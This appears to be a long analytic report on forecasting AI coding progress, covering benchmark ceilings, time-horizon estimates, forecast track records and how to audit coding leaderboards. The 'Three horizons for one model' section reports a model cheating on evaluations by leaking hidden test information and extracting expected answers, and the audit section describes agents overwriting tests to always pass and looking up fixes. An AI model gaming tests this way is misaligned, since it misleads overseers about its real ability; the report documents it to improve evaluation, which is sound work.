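The ceiling also determines whether progress appears to have slowed. On Verified, the top score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. With a ceiling of 100%, the log-odds rose from 1.09 to 1.44, a gain of 0.35. With a ceiling of 83.6%, they rose from 2.15 to 3.40, a gain of about 1.25. The table compares these gains with the average six-month gain between August 2024, when GPT-4o scored 33.2%, and August 2025.

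| Assumed ceiling | Average gain per half-year, August 2024 to August 2025 | Gain in the next six months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 92.2% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
| 83.6% | 1.29 | 1.25 |

Progress slowed by more than half if we assume the highest ceiling, but hardly slowed at all if we assume the lowest. In the second case, score gains shrank because the benchmark was running out of fair tasks. The scores alone are not enough to tell which ceiling is right, because each gives a plausible curve for the same three data points.

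Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which rules out 83.6% as a hard limit but does not prove that the slowdown was real. If constant errors affect the scores, the curve's ceiling is 1 − b(1 − m), which rises as agents pass more of the flawed tasks. A ceiling of 83.6% could therefore have been nearly right for earlier agents and wrong for Claude Mythos Preview. With a ceiling of 100%, the jump from 80.9% to 93.9% is a gain of 1.29 in log-odds, more than three times the gain of the previous six months.

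A low ceiling also magnifies small errors. At a score of 80.9%, one more solved task adds 0.013 to the log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, and about 0.08 if it is 83.6%. The interpretation that progress is steady therefore depends heavily on a few tasks. A forecaster should fit the curve with several ceilings and report how much the forecast dates change.

### From a score to a time horizon

A time horizon has no ceiling in principle, but one converted from a benchmark score is still limited by the benchmark's ceiling.

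METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains how to estimate a time horizon from a benchmark's overall score. Estimating both the horizon and how steeply success falls with task length requires results for individual tasks. When only an overall score is available, METR assumes an average steepness from its own tasks, so that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. It then finds the horizon at which the average predicted success across the benchmark's tasks equals the actual score.

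On METR's tasks, this shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method. METR warns that the shortcut can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, for example, success falls more steeply with task length than METR's standard value implies, so the shortcut greatly overestimated o4-mini's horizons from its high scores.

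On Verified, the shortcut becomes unstable at high scores. If we take the middle of each time range in the developers' labels (about 4 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 8 hours), a score of 61% corresponds to a horizon of about 30 minutes, and one more point adds less than 2 minutes. At 93.9%, the horizon is about 10 hours, and one more point adds 2.5 hours.

A commenter in the forum discussion *claude mythos system card preview* did a similar conversion with task lengths estimated from the times of code changes. The 50% horizon rose from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 34.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. With the developers' labels, the same two scores give about 1.9 and 10 hours. The first method gives horizons about three times as long as the second, but the horizon grew between five and six times under both.

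The commenter had not published the method because the benchmark seemed to reach its limit well below 100%, and unless that limit was known, the horizons "could really be anything". Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% supports this concern. If the highest attainable score is 83.6% and the model passed no flawed tasks, it solved 97% of the sound ones. If flawed tasks are also equally common at every length, its horizon would be about 22 hours instead of 1.9.

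Success may also stop depending on task length. METR found that as GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, approached saturation, the best models did only slightly worse on long questions than on short ones. A time horizon means little in that case, and METR omits results where the link between length and success is too weak.

### Why is the SWE-bench trend steeper?

Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from task-by-task results on SWE-bench Verified for six models. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 37-fold at the first rate and about 6-fold at the second.

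| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks (minutes) | Horizon on Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.42 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.56 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o | 9.17 | 5.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18.22 | 5.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 28.98 | 16.88 |
| o1 | 39.21 | 51.21 |

The strongest model has similar horizons on the two sets, but the weakest has a horizon almost eight times as long on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the human time estimates explain this difference. They used an estimate of 3.9 minutes for tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, but their engineers took a geometric mean of 32.9 minutes on the four they carried out. For tasks labelled as taking one to four hours, the estimate of 120 minutes was close to the measured 131.6.

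Short tasks determine the horizons of weak models, so labels that are too low for those tasks make early horizons too short and the trend too steep. If these labels are about eight times too low, Claude 3 Opus's horizon on Verified becomes about 7 minutes, close to its 6.42 minutes on METR's tasks. Four tasks are too few to prove that this error explains the gap, and nobody timed any tasks between 15 minutes and an hour. Better scaffolds may also have made the trend steeper, because the Verified results come from the public leaderboard, where scaffolds differ between entries.

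The difference between the two rates matters more for a forecast than an error in the level. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimates that a tenfold error in all the horizons would move a predicted date by only about two years. Tenfold growth takes 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at one doubling every seven months. The effect of an error in the rate grows with the length of the forecast. Going from o1's 39 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes eight doublings, or about 1.5 years at 70 days each and 3.1 years at 143 days each.

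The level of the trend line also depends on whose working time is used. OpenAI's time labels for Verified are for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its horizons are closer to the working time of a new employee or outside contractor than to that of an experienced one. Mixing newcomers' and experienced workers' times in one trend would create an error several times larger than most real gains between successive models.

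### What horizon do maintainers' verdicts give?

METR also converted the results of its maintainer study into horizons, once with the automated grades and once with the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Automated grading (minutes) | Maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

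For Claude Sonnet 4.5, automated grading gives a horizon of 50 minutes, and the maintainers' decisions give 8 minutes. METR considers this difference in level the most robust result of its horizon analysis. The exact values are less certain because several of the horizons based on maintainers' decisions are close to or below 3.9 minutes, the shortest task length in the data.

The horizons do not show whether maintainers saw slower progress. The maintainers' five values go up and down with no clear trend. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 to 2 months, so the automated horizon's doubling time could be anywhere from 13 years shorter than the maintainers' to two months longer. METR considers the interval too wide to take seriously, so a forecaster should not use it to adjust a doubling time.

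### Did maintainers see slower progress?

METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores by release date and found that the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5). The 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points, so the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The estimate varies with the choices behind it:

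| Comparison | How much more slowly the maintainers' rate rose (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

In METR's data, GPT-5 was not the leading model on Verified when it was released. Leaving it out cuts the difference by more than half and makes it far less certain. On scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automated score, though chance could explain that. The difference is statistically significant without the adjustment for how strictly maintainers judge human patches, but that strictness is then counted as a failure of the agents.

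The first and third rows also imply approximate rates of improvement. Because the adjustment divides the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68, the two differences are consistent only if the automated score rose by about 28 points a year and the acceptance rate by about 12.5, or 18 after the adjustment. The adjusted acceptance rate therefore rose about two thirds as fast as the automated score. The 68% baseline has a 95% interval of 54% to 80%. At the low end, the adjusted difference would be about 5 points a year, and at the high end about 12.

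The adjusted acceptance rate can grow by fewer points a year than the automated score even if the automated score has not become less accurate over time. Adjusted acceptance averaged about 58% of the automated score. If that proportion were the same for every model, acceptance would rise about 16 points a year when the automated score rose 28, a difference of 12 points a year. METR's estimate of the difference, 9.6 points a year, is within its margin of error of 12, so the result fits a constant proportional error as well as it fits a changing one. If the proportion held for later models, adjusted acceptance would reach 50% when the automated score reached about 86%.

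## Have forecasts based on coding scores come true, and do other measures agree?

Forecasters made several public predictions of the top SWE-bench Verified score for dates in 2025 and early 2026. On those dates, the top score was 6 to 11 points lower than predicted. By April 2026, it had passed all the predictions.

### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues predicted that in January 2026 the best published agents, whose builders had tuned the tools and prompts, would score 87% on Verified, and that models in one simple scaffold would score 54%. (Their introduction gives 85% and 55%.) The scaffold already made a large difference when they wrote. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

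Their two-step method predicts an Elo rating from a release date, then a benchmark score from that rating. They used only models that led at release for the first step and all the models they had for the second.

They tested the method on 38 older models and six benchmarks of mathematics, science questions, reasoning and following instructions, none of which involved agents. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting the method to all earlier groups. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's other benchmark scores reduced the typical error from 9.5 points to 8.2, but many leading models lacked the necessary scores. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast made almost a year ahead would be.

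The best reported score in January 2026 was 80.9%, so the forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error. The same curve predicted a score of 90% around March 2026. Anthropic published 93.9% in April, so the forecast was about a month early.

### Which score should settle the question?

The 87% forecast was for the best published result from any agent, so it should be compared with 80.9%. The 54% forecast should be compared with a result from a simple, fixed scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4% on the Vals AI leaderboard, which uses one scaffold for all models, and GPT-5.2 reportedly scored 74% in Epoch AI's upgraded set-up. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, which stopped an agent after 50 messages, and a strict test would run the newer models in it. But these scores are about 20 points above the forecast, which is too large a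 difference for the scaffold alone to explain.

The forecast for tuned agents was somewhat too high, and the forecast for simple agents was much too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between the two, but the actual gap was about 5 points. A forecaster who checked only the top score would miss the large error for simple agents. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the recent shift to reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer.

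### Two more forecasts for Verified

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in AI careers and expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for the top SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 88%. Some argued that developers tune their models for this benchmark, and others that scores rise fast once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. The survey at first gave the top score as 55% and only later added the 71.7% scored by OpenAI's o3, so some respondents started from too low a figure.

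The third forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It predicted that agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calls progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow. It gives the best actual score as 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, which is a rise of 2.5 points.

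A rival grading, *Checking in on AI-2027*, concluded that the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September. That is hard to reconcile with SWE-bench Verified, where the best single-attempt score was still 80.9% the following February. Agents scored higher when they made several attempts at each task, and Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 80.2% that way. The scenario's forecast looked clear but did not specify the number of attempts, so it could be graded two ways.

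The table also includes the other benchmarks for which the same forecasters predicted scores. Cybench contains tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld contains simple tasks on a computer desktop, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, and a score of 1 equals the human experts' result.

| Forecast | Benchmark | Predicted | Actual |
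|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, tuned agents, January 2026 | Verified | 87% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI survey, end of 2025 | Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Futures Project, mid-2025 | Verified | 85% | 74.5% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, tuned agents, January 2026 | Cybench | 66% | 82% |
| Survey, end of 2025 | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, little tuning, January 2026 | RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 |
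| Survey, end of 2025 | RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Survey, end of 2025 | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| Survey, end of 2025 | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

Verified is the only benchmark in the table that fell short of its forecast. If agents in general had improved more slowly than people expected, the other results should have been low too, so the cause is more likely to be Verified itself or what forecasters assumed about it. The comparison is imperfect. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven problems, and some survey respondents forecast low Cybench scores because they thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

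### Wrong about agents, or wrong about the score?

A forecast of a benchmark score can be wrong because agents turned out weaker than expected or because the benchmark measured them badly. The survey's organisers doubted the second explanation. Epoch AI pointed out that only 5–10% of the tasks seemed flawed, and that 87% of all the tasks had been solved by at least one model in its own runs.

Both arguments are weaker than they look. OpenAI's later audit raised the estimated share of flawed tasks to at least 16%. The 87% counts every task that at least one model solved in those runs, and some models may have passed a flawed task by guessing or remembering a detail. The best agent, at 80.9%, was already close to that combined total.

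Whether a forecast of 87% was right depends on what it was meant to predict. It was wrong as a forecast of the leaderboard score, which was 80.9%. Under the error formula and values from the previous section, that score corresponds to a true success rate of about 90% on the sound tasks, so a forecast that agents would solve 87% of those tasks would have been right. But if METR's maintainers would still accept patches at about 58% of the automated rate, as they did for older models, only 47% of the patches would be good enough to merge, and a forecast of 87% would have been far too optimistic.

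The forecast of 90% by about March 2026 holds up better under this kind of check, because Claude Mythos Preview must have passed at least 93% of the sound tasks to get its score. The true figure could still be lower if the model remembered some of the fixes or if some of its wrong patches passed.

Epoch AI also mentions chance as an explanation for the shortfall in 2025. Variation between runs is too small to explain 7 points, but the timing of releases could. A single model raised the top score by 13 points in April 2026, so the forecasters would have looked too cautious if the survey had closed four months later. When scores rise in jumps, it is better to measure forecast error in months than in points. The survey and Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores three or four months too early, and *AI 2027* nine or ten months too early.

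### Do METR's time horizons agree?

METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 89 days for the time horizons of models released since 2024, measured on its own software tasks. A correction in March lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is about a third of one doubling. The period contained seven or eight doublings, so the correction changes the rate only slightly.

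*AI 2027* also forecast time horizons for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AI Futures Project, these horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the scenario's underlying model, while the score on Verified lagged far behind its forecast. Measured against the originally published graph, which contained an error, the horizons grew at only 0.66 times the predicted pace. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions, the project estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. That average also depends on the weighting, because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%.

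The time horizon estimated for any single model is uncertain. METR estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on-trend. The top of that interval is 2.2 doublings above the bottom, which is more than six months of progress at 89 days per doubling. An estimate with a range that wide can easily be on-trend.

### Three horizons for one model

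The uncertainty grew much larger in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

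| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The 270-hour estimate is about 4.6 doublings above the 11.3-hour one. With a doubling time of 89 days, the choice of rule shifts the model by more than 13 months along the trend line. It also determines whether the model ranks above or below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had earlier put at 16 hours or more.

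None of the rules is clearly right. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure probably makes the horizon too short, because an agent that cheats can sometimes solve the task honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 could still solve about three quarters of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose fixes it had looked up. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving them out would be fair if models cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks, but here it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Even before those exclusions, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's set would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

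METR does not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That is a sensible way to judge a model's risk, but a forecaster cannot cite the conclusion as new evidence for the trend or those benchmarks. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

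### How does the Epoch Capabilities Index link benchmarks?

A capability index avoids some of these problems because no single set of tasks has to cover the whole range from weak to strong models. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains why one benchmark cannot cover that range well. If all its questions are about equally hard, it separates only models near that level. If their difficulty varies widely, it has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

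Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

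Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. Suppose α is 1 for both benchmarks and one model scores 88% on the old and 12% on the new. Its capability is then 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 4 units harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 50% on the new one, the recent model is 4 units more capable, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

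The newest coding results need such links before they can extend a trend. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2 in November 2026, compared with 56.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores can't be added to a chart of Verified scores, but an index could place them because the two older models also have results on other benchmarks.

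Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and found that the capability of the leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). For comparison, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. On the public index, which uses a different scale, Epoch AI has put the recent rate at 15 points a year using data up to December 2025 and 14 points using data up to September 2026. So the index shows no sign of the sharp slowdown that Verified seemed to show in late 2025, which supports the view that Verified was running out of fair tasks.

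The index also passed a modest forecasting test. A straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated scores on the index over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date as a hard case because it was just before reasoning models appeared.

### What if the flawed benchmarks are left out?

The index includes Verified and other coding benchmarks, such as GSO and Terminal-Bench. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmarks have high error rates, which limit how high a model can score. They didn't rerun the index without the flawed coding benchmarks, but they did run two similar checks.

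One check refitted the index 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The trend therefore does not depend on Verified or any other single benchmark. This check can't reveal an error that most benchmarks share, because such an error remains whichever ones are dropped.

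The other check compared benchmarks that major developers report for their own models, including Verified, with ones they don't report, including GSO. If developers tune their models for the tests they publish, models should look more capable on the first group. They did, by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress. A random split of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so the result is weak evidence of tuning. Tuning would also leave the measured rate of progress unchanged if it raised every model's score by the same amount.

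Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with single-field versions and finds that Claude models of nearly every generation do better in software than their general level suggests. Anthropic's models have held all the top scores on Verified since April 2026, so a trend line through those scores partly reflects one developer's specialty. Epoch AI's online tool lets users build an index from benchmarks they choose, so anyone could test how the trend looks without Verified.

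### Why agreement can be misleading

Ho and colleagues fitted a formula for converting their capability values into METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). With scores from a single benchmark instead, the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The R² for Verified was negative, which means its scores predicted the horizons less accurately than giving every model the average would have. That figure is unreliable because few models had both results, but it gives no reason to use Verified as a substitute for METR's measure.

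Much of the 85% may come from time alone, so it may be weaker evidence for the index than it looks. Newer models score higher on nearly everything, and any two quantities that rise steadily for two years will correlate. A better test would compare models released within the same few months and check whether those with higher index values also have longer horizons.

The growth rates invite a similar mistake. According to the conversion formula, one unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up around April 2024, to 0.689 units a year. This gives a doubling time of

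ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.689) = 0.27 years

or about 100 days, close to METR's 89. But the number 3.69 itself comes from METR's horizons. Fitting it made the two rates similar from the start, so their closeness adds almost nothing.

The date of the speed-up is better evidence. Kwa and colleagues had also seen a possible change in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four, and nothing in the fitting forced the dates to match. It is still uncertain evidence, because Ho and colleagues' detection method reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data without one.

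### When does agreement count as confirmation?

Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence the more the causes of their errors differ. If two measures are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them multiplies the error by √((1 + ρ)/2). This reduces the error by 29% if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), but by 5% if ρ = 0.8. Similarly, an index of 59 benchmarks whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another is about as precise as an average of three benchmarks with unrelated errors. These correlations are illustrative, since none of the studies here measured them.

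Correlations between these measures should be high, because SWE-bench Verified, METR's tasks and the coding part of Epoch AI's index all test the same models, mostly on well-defined problems that a program can grade. An agent that searches for hidden answers will do so on all of them. Training on one kind of automatically graded task is also likely to help with the others, whether or not it helps with work that nobody can grade automatically. Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index takes most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public collection, so the two indices are not fully separate. They are not directly comparable either, because Anthropic's version adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks.

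Agreement between two measures is stronger evidence when a flaw in one could not have produced the same result in the other. Maintainers' reviews and measurements of how fast people work with AI both meet this condition better than another set of hidden tests. Results on speed have been mixed. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. AI Futures Project discusses this trial alongside a later survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median estimate of their coding speed-up was two times. The project judges that the effect on AI research as a whole was much smaller.

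A more recent estimate is higher. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a November 2026 commentary by thezvi, reports that METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3. The 1.9 figure is close to a threshold Anthropic had used, two years of progress in one. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, which the commentary disputes. METR's estimate concerns a different internal model, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but it does address how much faster the work gets done, a question many forecasters use coding scores to answer indirectly.

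## How should a coding leaderboard be audited?

Comparing a coding score with other measures can reveal a problem, but finding the cause requires auditing the benchmark itself. The steps below begin with cheap automatic checks so that engineers aren't paid to read tasks that don't run.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference patch and an empty patch | Broken environments, and tests that pass whatever the agent does | Tests that reject other correct patches |
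| 2. Replay on several machines | Results that depend on hardware, timing or installed software | Faulty tests that give the same result everywhere |
| 3. Review a random sample of passed and failed tasks | Strict tests, loose tests and vague prompts, and how common they are | Rare faults |
| 4. Test for memory | Solutions the model saw in training | Exposure that helps without leaving recognisable text |
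| 5. Read the agents' logs | Looked-up answers, broken tools, refusals | Remembered answers |
| 6. Repeat the runs | Differences due to chance | Errors that shift every run the same way |
| 7. Re-score under other rules | Rankings that depend on the formula or on a few tasks | Wrong results on single tasks |
| 8. Publish labels, versions and uncertainty | Mistakes in the audit, once other people can check it | Anything the auditors left out |

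### Patches with a known result

The reference patch should pass every task. If it fails one, the tests or the environment are faulty. An empty patch, which changes nothing, should fail every task. If it passes one, that task's tests don't depend on the agent's work.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the test's requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counts them as solved if the booking records stay the same.

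Auditors should also submit a patch designed to pass the tests without solving the task. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

None of these checks can find an overly strict test, because the reference patch passes even a test written around its own details.

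Replays catch faults that appear only on some machines. Because of timing problems, for example, only 39 of GSO's 102 tasks were valid in every replay. Chen and colleagues advise builders of speed benchmarks to check that the test programs make heavy use of the improved code and that each reference patch's gain is clearly larger than the timing noise. Replays are also worth repeating months later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's browser section had broken because the websites they used had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score by 28 points.

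### How many tasks should people review?

If reviewers check 100 random tasks from a benchmark and find 10 broken, the best estimate of the broken share in the whole benchmark is 10%, but a different sample could easily have contained 6 or 15 broken tasks. The 95% confidence interval is 4.9% to 17.6%, or about 25 to 88 tasks in a benchmark of 500. If all the broken tasks reject correct patches, the highest attainable score could be from 82% to 95%.

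| Tasks reviewed | Found broken | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 2–27% |
| 100 | 10 | 5–18% |
| 200 | 20 | 6–15% |
| 400 | 40 | 7–13% |

These intervals assume that the benchmark is much larger than the sample. A sample of 100 covers a fifth of a 500-task benchmark, so the interval should be about a tenth narrower.

More runs on the same tasks add much less information than more tasks. According to the blog Noqta, Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered 789 runs on 30 tasks and found that the tests misgraded about a third of the runs. If the runs were independent, that figure would be accurate to within about 3 points. But a faulty test tends to misgrade many runs of the same task. If each task's runs were either all graded correctly or all graded incorrectly, the audit would contain only 30 independent results, and the uncertainty range would widen to between 17% and 53%.

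### Why isn't it enough to review failures?

Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, and reviewers find that 50 of the 100 it failed are broken. That 50% rate applies only to the failed tasks. Across the whole benchmark, at least 10% of tasks are broken, and the share could in principle be as high as 90% because nobody has reviewed the 400 tasks the agent passed.

A random sample of the passed tasks fills the gap. If reviewers check 50 of them and find 2 broken, the estimate for the benchmark is

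overall rate = (100/500) × 50% + (400/500) × 4% = 13.2%

The interval for 2 in 50 runs from 0.5% to 14%, so the overall rate is probably between 10% and 21%.

Readers can easily mistake the flaw rate among tasks a model failed for the rate across a whole benchmark. OpenAI's figure of at least 59.4% flawed applied only to the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, but The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports it as the rate for all of SWE-bench Verified.

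An automatic filter creates the same problem if nobody reviews the tasks it clears. In OpenAI's audit of Pro, engineers reviewed the 286 tasks the filter had flagged. "Not broken" was not their most common verdict on any of them, so the filter seems to have raised few clear false alarms. But the audit does not show how many of the other 445 tasks were broken. If reviewers had checked a random 60 of them and found none broken, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the 445, about 22 tasks, were broken.

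To measure false acceptance, reviewers need a random sample of passing patches as well as a sample of tasks. A loose test causes a scoring error only when an agent submits a wrong patch that the test accepts, so the error rate can change with every new agent.

### Can AI models do the reviewing?

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, a tool in which a Claude model inspects a task's prompt, tests and environment and cites the file behind each fault it reports. Across 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, the tool reported major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

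The tool's reports are fairly accurate, but it misses many faults. People checked 25 of the major faults it had reported in Verified and fully confirmed 23. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 21 separate faults. The tool had found 14 of them. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be from 43% to 85%.

Its verdicts also depend on whether it is given only the task or also logs of agents' attempts. On average, only 53% of the faults it rated as major with the logs were also rated as major without them.

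A tool like this is useful for a first pass over every task. People can then review random samples of both the tasks it flagged and the tasks it cleared to estimate the overall error rate despite the tool's mistakes.

### What can memory tests and logs add?

Outsiders can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark by asking it about the fixes or by disguising the tasks. An auditor with access to the training data could search it directly. A 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra, compared models' results on short programming exercises with each exercise's similarity to the training data. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the most similar exercises than on the least similar. Difficulty may explain some of that gap, because common exercises may also be easier.

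*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to decide what they want to establish before reading any logs, because different claims need different evidence. One confirmed case of an agent deleting a database is enough for a safety warning. Correcting a trend line requires an estimate of how often a problem occurs, such as agents looking up answers, so auditors also need to know how often their log reader misses real cases or wrongly flags honest agents. The log should cover the agent's instructions, its actions and the grader's decision, since an error can come from any of them.

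Auditors can also learn from logs that a score is too low. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks and used a language model to search the logs. On three of the benchmarks, about 40% of the failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The team also found from the logs that the prompt in one τ-bench scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, so they had to discard those runs, which they had already paid for.

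Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. It scored 77.8% with automatic grading and 95.5% with manual grading. Auditors should also manually check the tasks marked as passed, because rechecking only the failures cannot lower a score.

### Repeated runs and hidden attempts

Repeated runs show how much a score varies by chance, but only if the developer reports all of them. Reiter (2025) describes how large developers submitted many variants of a model to Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and published only the best result.

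Testing several variants of a model and publishing only the best score raises the reported score even if the variants are equally good. Scores for Mistral's Devstral 2 on SWE-bench Verified varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If a developer ran ten equally good variants with that much variation, the best would score about 1.7 points above their true average. A leaderboard can prevent this by registering each entry before the run and publishing every result.

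Re-scoring needs results for each task. Chen and colleagues want readers to know how much each task counts, because a few can dominate a score. In a harmonic mean like SWE-fficiency's, the weight of task i is

weight = (1/rᵢ) / (sum over all tasks of 1/r)

where r is the agent's speedup divided by the reference speedup. An auditor can publish these weights, remove the heaviest tasks and check whether the ranking survives. Chen and colleagues also want readers to know which tasks have reference patches that stay reliably faster on different machines, so that they can recalculate the score on those tasks alone.

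### Ganhotra's audit trail

In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, which tasks they removed, and which unstated details the tests require. The account would also cover what the benchmark's owner did to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also show a score for that part. The same rule would apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

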